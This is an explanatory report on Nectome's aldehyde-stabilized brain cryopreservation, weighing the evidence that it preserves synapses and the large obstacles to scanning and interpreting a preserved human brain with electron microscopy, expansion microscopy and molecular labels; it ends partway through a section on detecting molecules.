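# Nectome and the problem of reading out a preserved brain

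## What Nectome preserves and how well it has been shown to work

Nectome is a company in Vancouver, Washington, that preserves brains chemically in the hope that someone can later recover the information in them. Its founder, Aurelia Song, formerly published and spoke as Robert McIntyre. She studied artificial intelligence and neuroscience at MIT. While working on her master's thesis, she came across a prize for showing that a whole mammalian brain could be preserved with its finest wiring intact. The prize was offered by the Brain Preservation Foundation, a non-profit. She volunteered there, looked at what the competitors were doing and decided she could win. She then joined 21st Century Medicine, a cryobiology company in California, and got a method working on rabbits in about nine months. She published it in 2015 with Greg Fahy, the senior author, and Nectome grew out of that work.

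Song and the Foundation both think long-term memories are stored in the brain's connectome, and the whole proposal depends on this view. A connectome is a map of every neuron and the synapses that join them. A neuron is a nerve cell with long, branching projections, and a synapse is the point where one neuron passes signals to another. When a neuron signals, a tiny bubble (vesicle) of chemical transmitter fuses with the cell's outer membrane and releases the transmitter into a narrow cleft, and receptors on the far side pick it up. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, and a single one can have 10,000 synapses. Estimates of the total number of synapses run from 150 trillion, the Foundation's figure, to Song's quadrillion. If memories lie in which synapses exist and how large they have grown, as Song and the Foundation think, then a brain that keeps its synapses keeps the memories.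 This leaves open whether the molecules at each synapse also matter, and whether they survive.

Song explained what she wanted to do with such a brain in a 2018 talk, *Nectome and aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation*. Her model was the Visual6502 project, in which a few enthusiasts photographed a dead 6502, an early computer chip, through a microscope and mapped its transistors and connections. They then ran the resulting circuit in software, where it could play games written for the original. She proposed to do the same with a human brain by preserving, imaging and simulating it. "It's not really a difference of kind, merely a difference of scale," she told the audience. That understates the difficulty of the brain project, since the people who mapped the 6502 already knew what a transistor does.

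Song's stated aim has changed since 2018, when it was simulation. In 2019 she described the work as preserving memory, "not reading or decoding it". By March 2026, according to her *Less Dead* (2026), the company was "officially agnostic" about revival, and clients could say whether they would accept uploading, biological repair or something else. But Nectome still bonds the brain's molecules together with an aldehyde. The Foundation wrote in its second prize announcement, *A technology designed to preserve synapses across the whole brain* (2018), that this makes reviving biological function impossible. In 2018 Song compared the result to a book soaked in clear epoxy, which nobody could open without extreme techniques, though someone could still slice it and scan the pages. The method therefore still makes most sense for readout, which means recovering information by scanning and interpreting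 the tissue.

### The procedure

Aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation (ASC), the 2015 method, combines chemical fixation from neuroscience with cold storage from cryonics. Fixation works almost instantly, but neuroscientists had no way to keep a fixed brain for a century. Cryonicists could keep a brain cold indefinitely, but they damaged it while adding the antifreeze.

Nectome delivers all its preservation chemicals by perfusion, which means pumping them through the blood vessels. Every neuron is close to a capillary, so chemicals pumped into the main arteries quickly reach the whole brain, provided the vessels are open.

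1. **Washout.** A pump takes over from the heart and replaces the blood with a clear solution that also cools the brain.
2. **Fixation.** The pump switches to a 3% solution of glutaraldehyde, a small molecule with two reactive ends. Song likens it to a pair of handcuffs: each end grabs a protein or another molecule, and the contents of the cell stop moving. The brain goes from the consistency of porridge to that of soft rubber.
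3. **Cryoprotectant.** Over several hours the operator raises the share of ethylene glycol, the antifreeze used in cars, from nothing to about 65%.
4. **Cooling.** At that concentration no ice can form, however slowly the brain cools or warms. In the original protocol it went down to about −135 °C and vitrified, which means it set like glass.

The invention is the order of steps 2 and 3, fixing the brain with glutaraldehyde before adding the cryoprotectant. The blood-brain barrier, the tight lining of the brain's vessels, slows the cryoprotectant's entry, so it draws water out of cells faster than it can enter them. In an unfixed brain, pumping it in quickly dehydrates the tissue and crushes the neurons, while pumping it in slowly gives the toxic solution time to break the tissue down. Cooling slows the damage but slows the cryoprotectant's entry just as much. Once glutaraldehyde has fixed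 the structure in place, the operator can take as many hours as the job needs. But Song found that even very long perfusion left the brain dehydrated until she solved the problem of the barrier, which she calls the hardest part of the nine months.

A rival approach leaves the brain unfixed and tries to reverse the shrinkage afterwards by rehydrating the tissue. The LessWrong post *Honey I shrunk the brain* reports that cells in one human case regained their general shape, but that the researchers checked the rehydrated tissue only with a light microscope, which cannot show whether the wiring could be traced.

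Nectome now plans to store people at −32 °C, the range of an industrial freezer. At that temperature the preserved tissue is free of ice but is not a glass, so molecules can still drift and react slowly. Song expects the tissue to last for centuries, which may well be right, but her estimate rests on chemical reasoning rather than a storage trial. The direct evidence covers a much shorter period. In one test, she kept half a rat brain at 60 °C for twelve hours and saw no extra damage. *Brain Freeze*, which Song co-wrote for Asterisk, gives the rule of thumb that every drop of 10 °C halves the speed of chemical reactions. By this report's calculation, that makes twelve hours at 60 °C equivalent to about eight days at room temperature, close to Song's "week", and about ten months at −32 °C. If reactions slowed threefold per 10 °C instead of twofold, the equivalent at −32 °C would be some 34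 years.

### The two prizes

The Foundation's rules required a connectome that stayed traceable, so that one could follow each synapse back to the two neurons it joins, and storage likely to last at least a hundred years. The rabbit brain won the small-mammal prize in February 2016, narrowly ahead of an entry from a team at the Max Planck Institute of Neurobiology. The pig brain won the $80,000 large-mammal prize in 2018.

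Ken Hayworth, the neuroscientist who runs the Foundation, did much of the checking himself. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreserved Rabbit Brain Evaluation Images* reports that he and Michael Shermer, one of its advisers, watched the full procedure on the rabbit on 25 September 2015. According to Song's *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation* (2026), Hayworth kept tamper-proof stickers on the samples whenever he was not watching them, then took the finished pieces to his own institute to cut and image them. He used a form of electron microscopy (EM) in which an ion beam repeatedly shaves a few nanometres off the block and the microscope photographs each fresh surface, building up a stack of images that covers a volume. He and Sebastian Seung, a leading connectome researcher, then traced neurons through the stacks.

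Song says Hayworth scanned the prize brains at 8 and 16 nanometres. The pig files that the Foundation lists in its *Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreserved Pig Brain Evaluation Images* are at 16 and 32 nanometres. Synapses are about 100 nanometres wide, so the 16-nanometre files should still be sharp enough for tracing. The two accounts also differ on how much of the work on the pig brain Hayworth saw. Song says he was present while she preserved it, but the Foundation mentions only that he watched it being taken out of storage at −135 °C, warmed and cut.

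The pig result is based on four places in the brain, one picked pseudo-randomly in each of four thin sections, plus several other regions that the Foundation describes as similar. None of the posted volumes is more than 46 micrometres along any side. By the author's calculation, the four total about 72,000 cubic micrometres, less than a ten-thousandth of a cubic millimetre. In these volumes, the synapses looked as well preserved as in other brains that neuroscientists fix for this kind of research, and the projections "appear traceable". The worst flaw was scattered abnormal clumps of fat inside cells, which did not seem to interfere with tracing.

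One could raise minor objections to the judges' independence. Song had volunteered for the Foundation, which also helped fund the experiments it later judged, as it notes in *21st Century Medicine's Aldehyde-Stabilized Cryopreservation*. But the Foundation put the image files online, so anyone who distrusts the judges can trace the neurons again.

The more serious limit is that both animals were alive when the pump took over from the heart. Song's team could therefore switch from blood to washout without a gap, which the law does not allow anyone to do to a person.

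### Starting after death

In humans, preservation can begin only after legal death is declared, and by then blood has stopped flowing. The cells lining the capillaries swell and red blood cells stack up inside them, which soon blocks fluid, including the fixative needed for preservation, from reaching parts of the brain.

Song at first thought she might have two hours after death to begin perfusion. She changed her mind largely because of what she saw in donated human brains. The best of them came from a 46-year-old man who had died of ALS, a motor neuron disease, and whose body she perfused about 90 minutes after death. Some regions did not perfuse at all. Even in one that did, the micrograph shows a wide empty margin around a capillary, where fluid had collected, and the tissue between the cell bodies is blurred. Hayworth looked at the images and did not think the tissue was traceable.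 Song believes it is the best-preserved whole human brain in the world, and says every other human brain she has preserved after an appreciable delay failed in the same way.

Experiments on rats then led her to a limit of twelve minutes from death to the start of the procedure, with a blood thinner given beforehand. Nectome will therefore take only people whose death is planned, under assisted-dying laws. The limit also assumes a quick death, because in a slow decline poor circulation damages the brain before the person dies.

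In March 2026 Song, LaVergne and Wróbel posted a preprint that moved the test to pigs, whose hearts and vessels resemble ours. The abstract, reprinted in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Ultrastructural preservation of a whole large mammal brain*, reports "connectomically traceable whole brains" and a "perfusability window" of about 14 minutes after cardiac arrest, within which washout has to begin. Kalfus, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *How Long Is the Brain Perfusable After Global Ischemia?*, trace that figure to only three pigs. One was well preserved after 13.8 minutes without blood flow, but two others, after 18.3 and 22.8 minutes, were not. These cases don't show where the limit lies between 13.8 and 18.3 minutes, and a single success doesn't show how often preservation would fail at 13.8 minutes.

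That review is cautious, even though two of its four authors work at Nectome. It covers 60 studies of brains perfused after circulation had stopped completely. Longer delays clearly made perfusion worse, but there was no consistent sharp threshold. In one set of rabbits, the brain's vessels filled completely after delays of less than five minutes, small gaps appeared by seven and a half minutes, and about half the brain stayed empty at fifteen. Those experiments used a suspension of carbon particles, which can itself block vessels, so they probably understate how well a clean fixative would perfuse. Some other groups got at least partial flow after 30 or even 60 minutes, often with cooling or drugs. The authors are highly confident that nobody has yet replicated a protocol that reliably gives near-complete perfusion in nearly all brains after any defined delay.

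They also mention in passing that cerebral white matter in the post-mortem pig work showed "preservation deficits", especially in watershed areas, where the outer edges of two arteries' territories meet. White matter has few synapses, but it consists mostly of axons, including the long ones that link distant parts of the brain. Where a stretch of axon is missing, nobody can trace the synapses at its far end back to their neuron, even if the synapses in the cortex are perfectly preserved.

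### A rat, a random number generator and eight slices

Andrew Critch, a co-founder of the philanthropic Survival and Flourishing Fund, wanted to see the method work before he backed it. He visited the laboratory and watched Song give a rat the blood thinner. After the rat's heart stopped, Critch timed five minutes to represent how long surgery would take on a larger body. Song's best surgical time on a pig is four and a half minutes. Washing out the blood, fixing the brain and slowly raising the cryoprotectant concentration took another nine hours. Critch and Song then checked the brain by eye for patches the fluid had missed and found none.

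Song cut the brain in half. One hemisphere stayed overnight at −32 °C and the other in an oven at 60 °C, the durability test mentioned above. The next day they sliced both, and Critch used a quantum random number generator to pick four slices from each. He took the eight slices to an electron microscopy facility at Berkeley. After consulting several neuroscientists, he concluded that the brain was traceable and that the hot and cold halves were nearly identical. Nectome received a $550,000 investment on his recommendation.

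Critch chose the slices himself, and Song could not have known which ones he would take, which makes the test more credible. But it involved only one rat, and Song wrote the published account.

### "Every synapse"

*Less Dead* describes a protocol "capable of preserving every synapse". Hayworth similarly said of the rabbit, in the Brain Preservation Foundation's *Newly invented Aldehyde-Stabilized Cryopreservation procedure wins Brain Preservation Prize*, "Every neuron and synapse looks beautifully preserved across the entire brain." Nobody has looked at every synapse in a rabbit, a pig or a rat, so the tests only support claims about the samples examined.

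A simple calculation, again the author's own, shows how strong this evidence is. Suppose that a share *p* of all the slice-sized regions in the rat's brain is bad. One random slice then passes with probability 1 − *p*, and eight independent slices all pass with probability (1 − *p*)⁸, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.31. Eight passes therefore rule out, at 95% confidence, only a brain in which more than about 31% of regions are bad. For the pig's four locations, the same calculation gives 53%. Lowering the bound to 1% would take 299 random slices without a single failure, and even 1% of a human brain is over a trillion synapses. The eight slices were also not fully independent, since they came from two halves of the same brain, and the calculation applies only to that animal.

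This is a worst case, and the truth is probably much better. Perfusion tends to fail in patches, and a patch the size of a slice is hard to miss. The pig preprint includes light-microscope images of wide areas in which the well-preserved brain looks sound and the badly preserved one is full of white holes. If gross inspection reliably caught every failure, a few high-magnification samples would be good evidence about the rest of the brain.

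A brain that looks well perfused can still be damaged at the scale that matters for tracing. *Perfusion quality does not necessarily predict ultrastructural preservation after hyperosmotic brain perfusion* (Slaughter, Garrood and colleagues, 2026) describes three human brains and one dog brain that looked adequately perfused to the eye and on scans, but had shrunken cells and distorted membranes under the electron microscope. Two dehydrating agents in the fixative caused the damage. Nectome uses a different recipe, so the result is not evidence that ASC causes the same damage. The evidence so far suggests that ASC can preserve synapses very well wherever the fluid arrives in time, but no one has yet measured how much of a brain this covers, or how often.

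The evidence for people is thinner still, and Nectome has yet to show a traceable human brain. When the Foundation awarded the pig prize in 2018, it said that a single laboratory demonstration was not enough and that it did not support offering ASC to patients. The Foundation has since drawn up a plan for accreditation, and in March 2026 Song hoped to earn it and begin preserving people within the year. In May, Hoodline's *Portland brain freezing startup plots leap from pig to people* (2026) reported that Nectome meant to invite terminally ill volunteers to Oregon within months. By early December, Nectome appears to have had neither accreditation nor a first client. *Organ donation and brain preservation after assisted dying* (German, Grotemeyer and colleagues, 2026) is a case report published in September, but it is the work of a group centred on the University Hospital in Erlangen, Germany.

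## Scanning a fixed brain with electron microscopy or expansion microscopy

Nectome's early federal money was partly for scanning preserved brains. In 2016 the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH) gave the company a small-business grant, R41 MH112318, with its founder as principal investigator. The grant totalled $915,835 over two years, according to Inknowvation's *Whole Brain Nanoscale Preservation/Imaging*. In the abstract, which Grantome reprints, Nectome proposed to make EM and expansion microscopy (ExM) work on whole brains. ExM swells tissue inside a gel until a light microscope can make out its fine structure. Both methods normally rely on chemicals diffusing into a thin piece of tissue, which Nectome said was limited to 150 micrometres. It planned to pump the chemicals through the blood vessels instead, as it already did with glutaraldehyde, and to combine both methods with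 ASC.

Ed Boyden's group at MIT, which invented ExM, worked on part of this under a subcontract. In a 2018 statement, the MIT Media Lab said the aim was to combine some of Nectome's chemistry with ExM to see mouse brain circuits better, and that Boyden had no personal affiliation with the company. MIT ended the arrangement that April. Korosec reported in *MIT Ends Contract With Nectome, the 100% Fatal Brain Freeze Startup* (2018) that the decision followed an MIT Technology Review article about how Nectome was promoting its service. MIT cited the company's public statements and the science behind its commercial plans, and noted that nobody knows which biomolecules a brain has to keep.

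The grant record lists two papers, both from Boyden's group. One is a collection of ExM protocols for cells and tissues. The other, *Feasibility of 3D Reconstruction of Neural Morphology Using Expansion Microscopy* (Yoon, Dai and colleagues, 2017), examines whether molecular labels could help software trace neurons in expanded tissue. Neither shows an expanded whole brain, so the grant left that idea unproven. The closest work to a whole mammalian brain on the group's publication list, *Tools for mapping the molecules and structure of the brain*, is a 2025 paper on whole mouse embryos.

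### Electron microscopy

The judges have already used EM to image small pieces of the prize-winning ASC brains. Glutaraldehyde is also a standard fixative for EM, so there is little doubt about the chemistry, but scaling up from small pieces to a whole brain is difficult.

*Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole process at close to the largest scale anyone has managed. The project, MICrONS, recorded the activity of neurons in a 1.3 × 0.87 × 0.82 millimetre block of one mouse's visual cortex, then mapped the block. Unstained tissue has very little contrast under an electron microscope, so laboratories soak it in heavy metals, which stick mainly to membranes and darken the outline of each cell. They then harden the tissue in resin so that a knife can cut it. The MICrONS block was several times thicker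 than the 150-micrometre limit in Nectome's grant, which suggests that the metals can soak in much further than that.

A machine cut the block into 27,972 sections, each about 40 nanometres thick. This took twelve days, and people watched in shifts around the clock, because losing several neighbouring sections would leave a gap too wide to follow a thin axon across. Five electron microscopes then photographed 26,652 of the sections at a resolution of about 4 nanometres, which took roughly six months and produced 2 petabytes (2 million gigabytes) of data. Software stitched some 95 million image tiles together and aligned the sections into a volume. But a knife change and a re-trimming of the block split the volume in two, and the team had to trace the two parts separately.

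A neural network estimates whether neighbouring points in the image belong to the same cell, and software then joins the points into neurons. Tracing errors are either splits, which break one neuron into pieces, or merges, which join pieces of different neurons. Merges are especially bad for a connectome because they create connections that never existed. In the MICrONS data, more than 10,000 pairs of neurons at first appeared to share four or more synapses. According to *NEURD offers automated proofreading and feature extraction for connectomics* (2025), about 97% of those pairs were merge errors.

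The software was better at finding synapses. It detected 524 million. In hand-checked samples, 96% of its detections were real, but it missed 11% of the synapses.

People then had to correct the tracing. By September 2024 they and their software had made over a million edits, but of the about 84,000 neurons that the team had separated from one another, only 1,433 had corrected axons. Many of the 1,433 were still incomplete. An axon takes 100 to 1,000 edits, and a full-time proofreader can make 400 to 600 a week, so correcting one axon takes between a day and two weeks. At that rate, the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take between 330 million and 3.3 billion years of full-time work. This estimate is very rough, since many human neurons are simpler than these and others are far longer, but nobody could map a human brain this way unless machines did nearly all the correcting.

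The next step up is a Harvard-led project to image 10 cubic millimetres of the mouse hippocampal formation, a region important for memory. HigherGov's *Brain Connects* lists $21.5 million in federal funding for it, from September 2023 to August 2028. The researchers plan to cut thicker sections and image them with a multi-beam electron microscope. Between images, they plan to shave the surface with an ion beam, as Hayworth did with the prize brains. Using thicker sections should avoid much of the distortion that ultra-thin cutting causes, but the ion beam destroys the tissue, whereas thin sections collected on tape can in principle be imaged again. The researchers expect tens of petabytes of data, and a whole mouse brain is 50 times larger than the volume they plan to image.

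Complete maps exist for fruit flies. Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome* covers all the neurons in the brain and nerve cord of one male. An earlier map of a fly's brain used 21 million EM images from Davi Bock's laboratory. Bock plans to image smaller volumes for researchers who lack the equipment, rather than move on to a bigger brain, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026).

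Andrew Payne works at E11 Bio, a non-profit developing a rival to EM. His *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (2024) adapts cost estimates from a Wellcome Trust report for a single mouse brain: $300 million for imaging, $800 million for alignment and automated tracing, and $7 billion to $21 billion for human correction. Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains* gives the Trust's overall projection as about $10 billion and 15 years. Payne says that correction accounts for more than 95% of the cost, though his figures give 86% to 95%. The Wellcome report dates from 2023, and its estimate for correction may well be too high by now. Software had already made over 164,000 of the MICrONS edits, and in 2026 Boyden's group published a new benchmark for automated proofreading.

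### Expansion microscopy

A light microscope cannot separate points closer together than about 200 nanometres, which is wider than a synapse. Expansion microscopy (ExM) gets around this limit by enlarging the tissue. *Expansion microscopy reveals neural circuit organization in genetic animal models* (2024) describes the usual method. Researchers add a linker molecule that attaches the tissue's proteins to a gel, then let the gel form throughout the tissue. Heat and detergent, or an enzyme, break down the tissue's own structure, leaving only the gel to hold the molecules in position. In water, the gel swells equally in every direction and carries the molecules apart. The standard version enlarges tissue about fourfold in each direction, and newer ones reach tenfold or twentyfold.

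*Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue* (Tavakoli, Lyudchik et al., 2025) showed that expansion microscopy is good enough to trace densely packed neurons. The method, LICONN, uses three interlocking gels, two of which swell, to enlarge the tissue about 16 times, giving an effective resolution of about 20 nanometres sideways and 50 nanometres in depth. Electron microscopy is still sharper, but LICONN needs only a standard confocal microscope, and antibodies can mark particular proteins in the same tissue. The team imaged about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex in six and a half hours.

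The tracing was accurate, but the tests were small. Two people traced 37 stretches of axon, 880 micrometres in all, without seeing the fluorescent marker that showed the right path. They made one error, which gives the published rate of 1.1 errors per millimetre. With a single error over that length, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.03 to 6 errors per millimetre. Even at 1.1, a tracer would make about 20 errors along the longest excitatory axon in MICrONS, which is 18.9 millimetres long.

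Automated tracing correctly identified 92.8% of the links along a set of hand-traced neurons, an accuracy Tavakoli and colleagues consider comparable to the best EM results. Human correction raised this to 95.6%. Dendritic spines, the tiny knobs where most excitatory synapses sit, are more worrying for readout. Even an expert working from the raw images could not trace about 7% of them back to a parent dendrite, so nobody would know which neuron was receiving the signal at the synapses on those spines.

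Payne expects ExM to match the resolution and throughput of EM at a tenth of the imaging cost, but that is a developer's forecast for whole-brain work. The heating and swelling permanently ruin the original tissue, but the gel survives imaging, so ExM has the advantage that a laboratory can wash out one set of antibodies and apply another. *Years-long stability of X10 expansion microscopy hydrogels* (2026) suggests that the gels may also keep for a long time, which would matter for a scan that took years.

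### Would an ASC brain expand?

Tavakoli and colleagues perfused their mice with 4% formaldehyde and 10% acrylamide, a building block of the gel, so fixation also prepared the tissue to bond with the gel. They used no glutaraldehyde, while Nectome fixes brains with a 3% solution of it.

Glutaraldehyde could interfere with several steps of expansion microscopy (ExM). It ties proteins together more firmly than formaldehyde does, so the tissue may not soften enough to swell evenly. It also reacts with amines, the chemical groups standard ExM uses to attach proteins to the gel. LICONN's general protein stain binds to amines as well, so the images could be fainter. Antibodies may also fail to bind if the fixative has altered or hidden the sites they recognise.

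Small doses of glutaraldehyde do not seem to prevent expansion. *SARS-CoV-2 nucleocapsid protein adheres to replication organelles before viral assembly* treated stained cells with 0.25% glutaraldehyde for 15 minutes before adding the gel, and the samples expanded 4.2-fold. *Microtubule-sliding modules based on kinesins EG5 and PRC1-dependent KIF4A* fixed human cells for ten minutes in formaldehyde with 0.25% glutaraldehyde, then labeled their cytoskeleton with antibodies for ExM. Both experiments used thin layers of cultured cells, while ASC uses twelve times that concentration of glutaraldehyde on a whole brain, so neither shows whether anyone could trace axons through expanded ASC tissue.

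LICONN might get around the amine problem because it attaches proteins to the gel with epoxides, which react with a wider range of chemical groups. A direct and fairly cheap test would be to put a few slices of an ASC brain through LICONN next to slices fixed in the usual way, then compare how evenly they swell, how well they take antibodies and how often tracing errors occur. The slices need not be very thin, since Tavakoli and colleagues also expanded some that were 300 micrometres thick, twice the limit in Nectome's grant. Without such a result, reading an ASC brain with ExM is more conjectural than reading it with EM.

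### Barcodes

E11 Bio hopes to eliminate most human correction by giving each neuron its own molecular label. In *Combinatorial protein barcodes enable self-correcting neuron tracing with nanoscale molecular context*, Park, Sheridan and colleagues (2025), working with Boyden, injected a mouse's hippocampus with viruses carrying the genes for 18 protein tags. Each infected neuron received a random selection of these genes and made the matching tags, which spread through its branches. The team later expanded the tissue fivefold and used antibodies to see which tags each piece of neuron contained. Two fragments with the same combination probably belong to the same cell, even if there is a gap between them.

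In 2017, Yoon and colleagues had to assume that such labels would fill the whole neuron. Park and colleagues did find their tags in axons, dendrites and spines. They imaged about 10 million cubic micrometres, ten times LICONN's volume, though with much coarser voxels (three-dimensional pixels) of 35 × 35 × 80 nanometres. With these tags, software could follow a neuron eight times further before making an error than with a single fluorescent label, but that is a fairly weak baseline, and the result doesn't show that barcodes beat EM or LICONN. Only 146 of the 298 cell bodies in the volume had any tag, and about a fifth of those shared their combination with another cell.

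These barcodes cannot be added to a brain that Nectome has already preserved, because neurons have to make the proteins from the viral genes, and fixation stops them from doing so. A client could in theory receive the viruses while alive, but that would require gene therapy across the entire brain of a dying person, and Park and colleagues injected only one region of a mouse's brain.

Payne predicted in December 2024 that the cost of mapping a mouse brain could fall a hundredfold within five years. Much of that saving would come from barcodes. A preserved human brain would benefit from the cheaper microscopes and faster software but not from the barcodes, so tracing its cells would still depend on their shapes and whatever natural molecules researchers could label.

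### Scanning one litre

Rounded down to a litre for simplicity, a human brain contains 10²⁴ cubic nanometres. A voxel 8 nanometres on each side takes up 512 cubic nanometres, so the litre holds about 2 × 10²¹ voxels. At one byte per voxel, that is 2 zettabytes, or 2 trillion gigabytes. Scaling up the 2 petabytes from MICrONS gives almost the same answer.

Imaging time depends on the speed of the machines. The table compares an assumed rate of a billion voxels a second with the rates two of the projects achieved.

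| Imaging rate | Machine-years for one litre | Machines needed to finish in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| A billion 8 nm voxels a second (assumed) | 62,000 | 6,200 |
| LICONN: 0.95 million µm³ in 6.5 hours | 780,000 | 78,000 |
| MICrONS: 0.93 mm³ in six months on five microscopes | 2.7 million | 270,000 |

LICONN recorded 17 million voxels a second, so the assumed machine is nearly 60 times faster. The gap in machine-years is smaller because LICONN's voxels are larger. Tavakoli and colleagues had not optimised for speed, and a 60-fold increase seems possible. Even then, someone would have to build thousands of microscopes and run them for a decade to read one brain.

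ExM also greatly increases the volume to be imaged, because swelling the litre of tissue 10 to 20 times in each direction produces 1,000 to 8,000 litres of gel. At LICONN's factor of 16, it would be about 4,100 litres, a cube 1.6 metres on a side. The lens that Tavakoli and colleagues used can focus only 0.6 millimetres into the gel. To go deeper without losing tissue, they imaged a layer, sliced most of it off, and imaged the next layer with some overlap so that software could join the two. Twelve rounds took them through 205 micrometres of the original tissue. At that pace, a ten-centimetre cube would take about 5,900 rounds, although a laboratory could cut the gel into blocks and work on many at once. Swelling the tissue further would make the images sharper, but the volume of gel grows with the cube of the expansion factor. Boyden's group posted a preprint on "thousandfold" expansion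 in 2026, but at anything like that factor in each direction, the method would work only for small samples.

Storage may be harder to solve than speed. Payne estimates that storing the raw images of one mouse brain in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion. A litre of brain tissue is about 2,000 times the volume of a mouse brain, so storing its images at the same price would cost over $2 trillion. He proposes processing the images as they arrive and keeping only a compressed version. This is reasonable in mouse research, where another animal can be scanned if needed. A preserved person's scan would depend on the tracing software available at the time, because if an ion beam had already removed the tissue, nobody could go back and correct the software's mistakes.

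## Identifying the molecules that a wiring map leaves out

Even a complete EM map with no tracing errors would lack much of what a simulation needs. It would show which neurons connect and how large their synapses are, but not what each synapse does. In 2018 Song compared such a map to a circuit diagram with the resistors and capacitors unmarked. For example, she said, researchers had the wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans* but still didn't know whether most of its synapses excite or inhibit.

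An excitatory synapse makes the receiving neuron more likely to fire, and an inhibitory one makes it less likely. The effect depends on the transmitter and the receptors across the cleft. Song counts hundreds of transmitters, and some neurons use more than one. A synapse's size roughly indicates its strength, but strength also depends on how many receptors the synapse has and how readily it releases vesicles. Ion channels, the protein pores that let charge in and out of a cell, affect how a neuron responds to its inputs, so two neurons with the same shape and wiring can behave differently. Neuromodulators such as dopamine spread beyond a single synapse and change how whole groups of neurons respond.

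Some neurons also connect through gap junctions, where protein channels let current pass directly from one cell to the next without a transmitter. Song said these are hard to see in EM and that some tissue preparations hide them completely. She thought a simulation without them would probably have problems. She also speculated that inhibition might mostly reduce activity across the whole network, in which case it might be enough to map the excitatory synapses and add general inhibition.

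Molecular annotation is meant to fill these gaps by marking on the map which proteins, transmitters and receptors are present, and where. A molecule can survive fixation but be undetectable, and even a long list of detected molecules can lack some that a simulation needs.

### Are the molecules still in place?

In 2026 Song argued, citing three studies, that fixation keeps almost all of a brain's proteins where they were, including any whose role nobody yet understands. A glutaraldehyde molecule is about 300 times lighter than a typical protein and enters a cell within seconds. Proteins that already couldn't cross the cell's membrane are even less able to once fixation has made them part of a gel.

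For the speed of fixation, Song relied on *Quantification of protein mobility and associated reshuffling of cytoplasm during chemical fixation* by Huebinger, Spindler and colleagues (2018). They made HeLa cells, a human cancer line, produce a fluorescent protein, bleached a spot two micrometres wide with a laser, and watched whether unbleached protein drifted in. In 2% glutaraldehyde, the drifting stopped in under four minutes, whereas Song gives the time as two minutes. In formaldehyde alone, some protein was still moving after more than an hour.

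Two extra minutes hardly matter for a structure that has lasted for years, but some patterns in a cell are much briefer. Cells switch many proteins on or off by attaching a phosphate group, and gradients of these modified proteins could fade within a second once the cell stops maintaining them. Huebinger and colleagues therefore warn against treating a fixed cell as a snapshot of a living one.

Their cells lay in a single layer, which the fixative reaches almost at once. The diffusion formula they quote gives about 50 hours for glutaraldehyde to soak through a centimetre of tissue, but only about a second for 25 micrometres. A reasonable guess is that no neuron sits farther than that from a capillary, so the formula supports Song's argument wherever the blood vessels are open.

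Song's second source is Wilhelm, Mandad and colleagues (2014), whose *Composition of isolated synaptic boutons reveals the amounts of vesicle trafficking proteins* includes a picture of a synapse crowded with 300,000 proteins. They stained 62 proteins and imaged them at a resolution of about 40 nanometres, so those proteins were still present and recognisable after fixation. But the picture is a model of an average synapse. For each protein, the team overlaid images of several hundred synapses to find its typical distribution, and they say their measurements "did not pinpoint actual positions". An average doesn't distinguish one person's brain from another's, so reading a particular brain would require the contents of each synapse.

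The third study, *Proteome, Phosphoproteome, and N-Glycoproteome Are Quantitatively Preserved in Formalin-Fixed Paraffin-Embedded Tissue* (Ostasiewicz et al., 2010), compared fixed tissue with fresh. Song describes the tissue as rat brain, but according to the abstract it was mouse liver. The team identified about 5,000 proteins in the fixed liver, the same as in fresh tissue, and found no significant difference in their amounts. The phosphate groups also survived, which is encouraging because they affect how a protein behaves.

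However, the researchers dissolved the tissue and counted the proteins they recovered, so the result shows that the proteins were present but not where they had been. They also used formaldehyde, the weaker fixative, and yields from formaldehyde-fixed tissue are not always so good. In *Residual tissue repositories as a resource for population-based cancer proteomic studies*, fixed tumour samples yielded 50–60% fewer protein fragments and 20% fewer proteins than frozen samples of the same tumour type. The losses may have come from the extraction rather than the fixation, but they show how hard it can be to get information out of crosslinked tissue.

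The case for proteins is still good. According to *Visualizing Protein Localizations in Fixed Cells*, formaldehyde makes some membrane receptors clump together that were spread out in the living cell, and adding 0.2% glutaraldehyde prevents this. But fixation can change a protein even when it stays in place. One of the fluorescent proteins that Huebinger and colleagues tested lost about 60% of its brightness within a minute of exposure to 2% glutaraldehyde, probably because the fixative had reacted with it.

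Lipids, the fatty molecules that make up membranes, are less securely preserved because aldehydes don't fix them. Huebinger and colleagues saw bubbles of membrane swell out from cells and burst under every aldehyde they tried, though with glutaraldehyde, at least, the bubbles contained no protein. Ceconello, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Chemical Fixation on Stimulated Raman Scattering Microscopy*, measured the light scattered by carbon-hydrogen bonds in lipids and proteins. Cells fixed in 1.5% glutaraldehyde gave a stronger signal than living ones, whereas alcohol disturbed the signal much more. This is evidence against a large loss of lipid, but glutaraldehyde has carbon-hydrogen bonds of its own, so a stronger signal doesn't necessarily mean that a cell has kept all its lipids. The membranes in the ASC images look intact, so most of the lipid has presumably stayed close to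 where it was. This evidence isn't enough to support Nectome's claim that it preserves almost every lipid.

Whether glutaraldehyde retains a small molecule depends on the molecule's chemistry. Glutamate and GABA, the brain's main excitatory and inhibitory transmitters, both have an amine group that glutaraldehyde can bind. *Review of Post-embedding Immunogold Methods for the Study of Neuronal Structures* notes that retaining transmitters of this kind requires high concentrations of glutaraldehyde. Once retained, they can last for years. In *Heterocellular Coupling Between Amacrine Cells and Ganglion Cells*, rat retinas that a laboratory had fixed and set in resin in the 1980s gave the same GABA signal as retinas prepared after 2000. Acetylcholine, another transmitter, has no such amine group, and dissolved ions also have nothing that glutaraldehyde can bind. Someone examining the preserved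 brain might still identify an acetylcholine neuron by the enzyme that makes the transmitter, since the enzyme is a protein.

### Can anyone detect them?

Researchers usually find a protein in fixed tissue with an antibody, a molecule that binds to one small site on its target. They attach a fluorescent dye to the antibody for light microscopy, or gold particles for EM, and see where the label collects. Crosslinks can alter or hide the binding site, and they can also make the tissue too dense for the antibody to enter.

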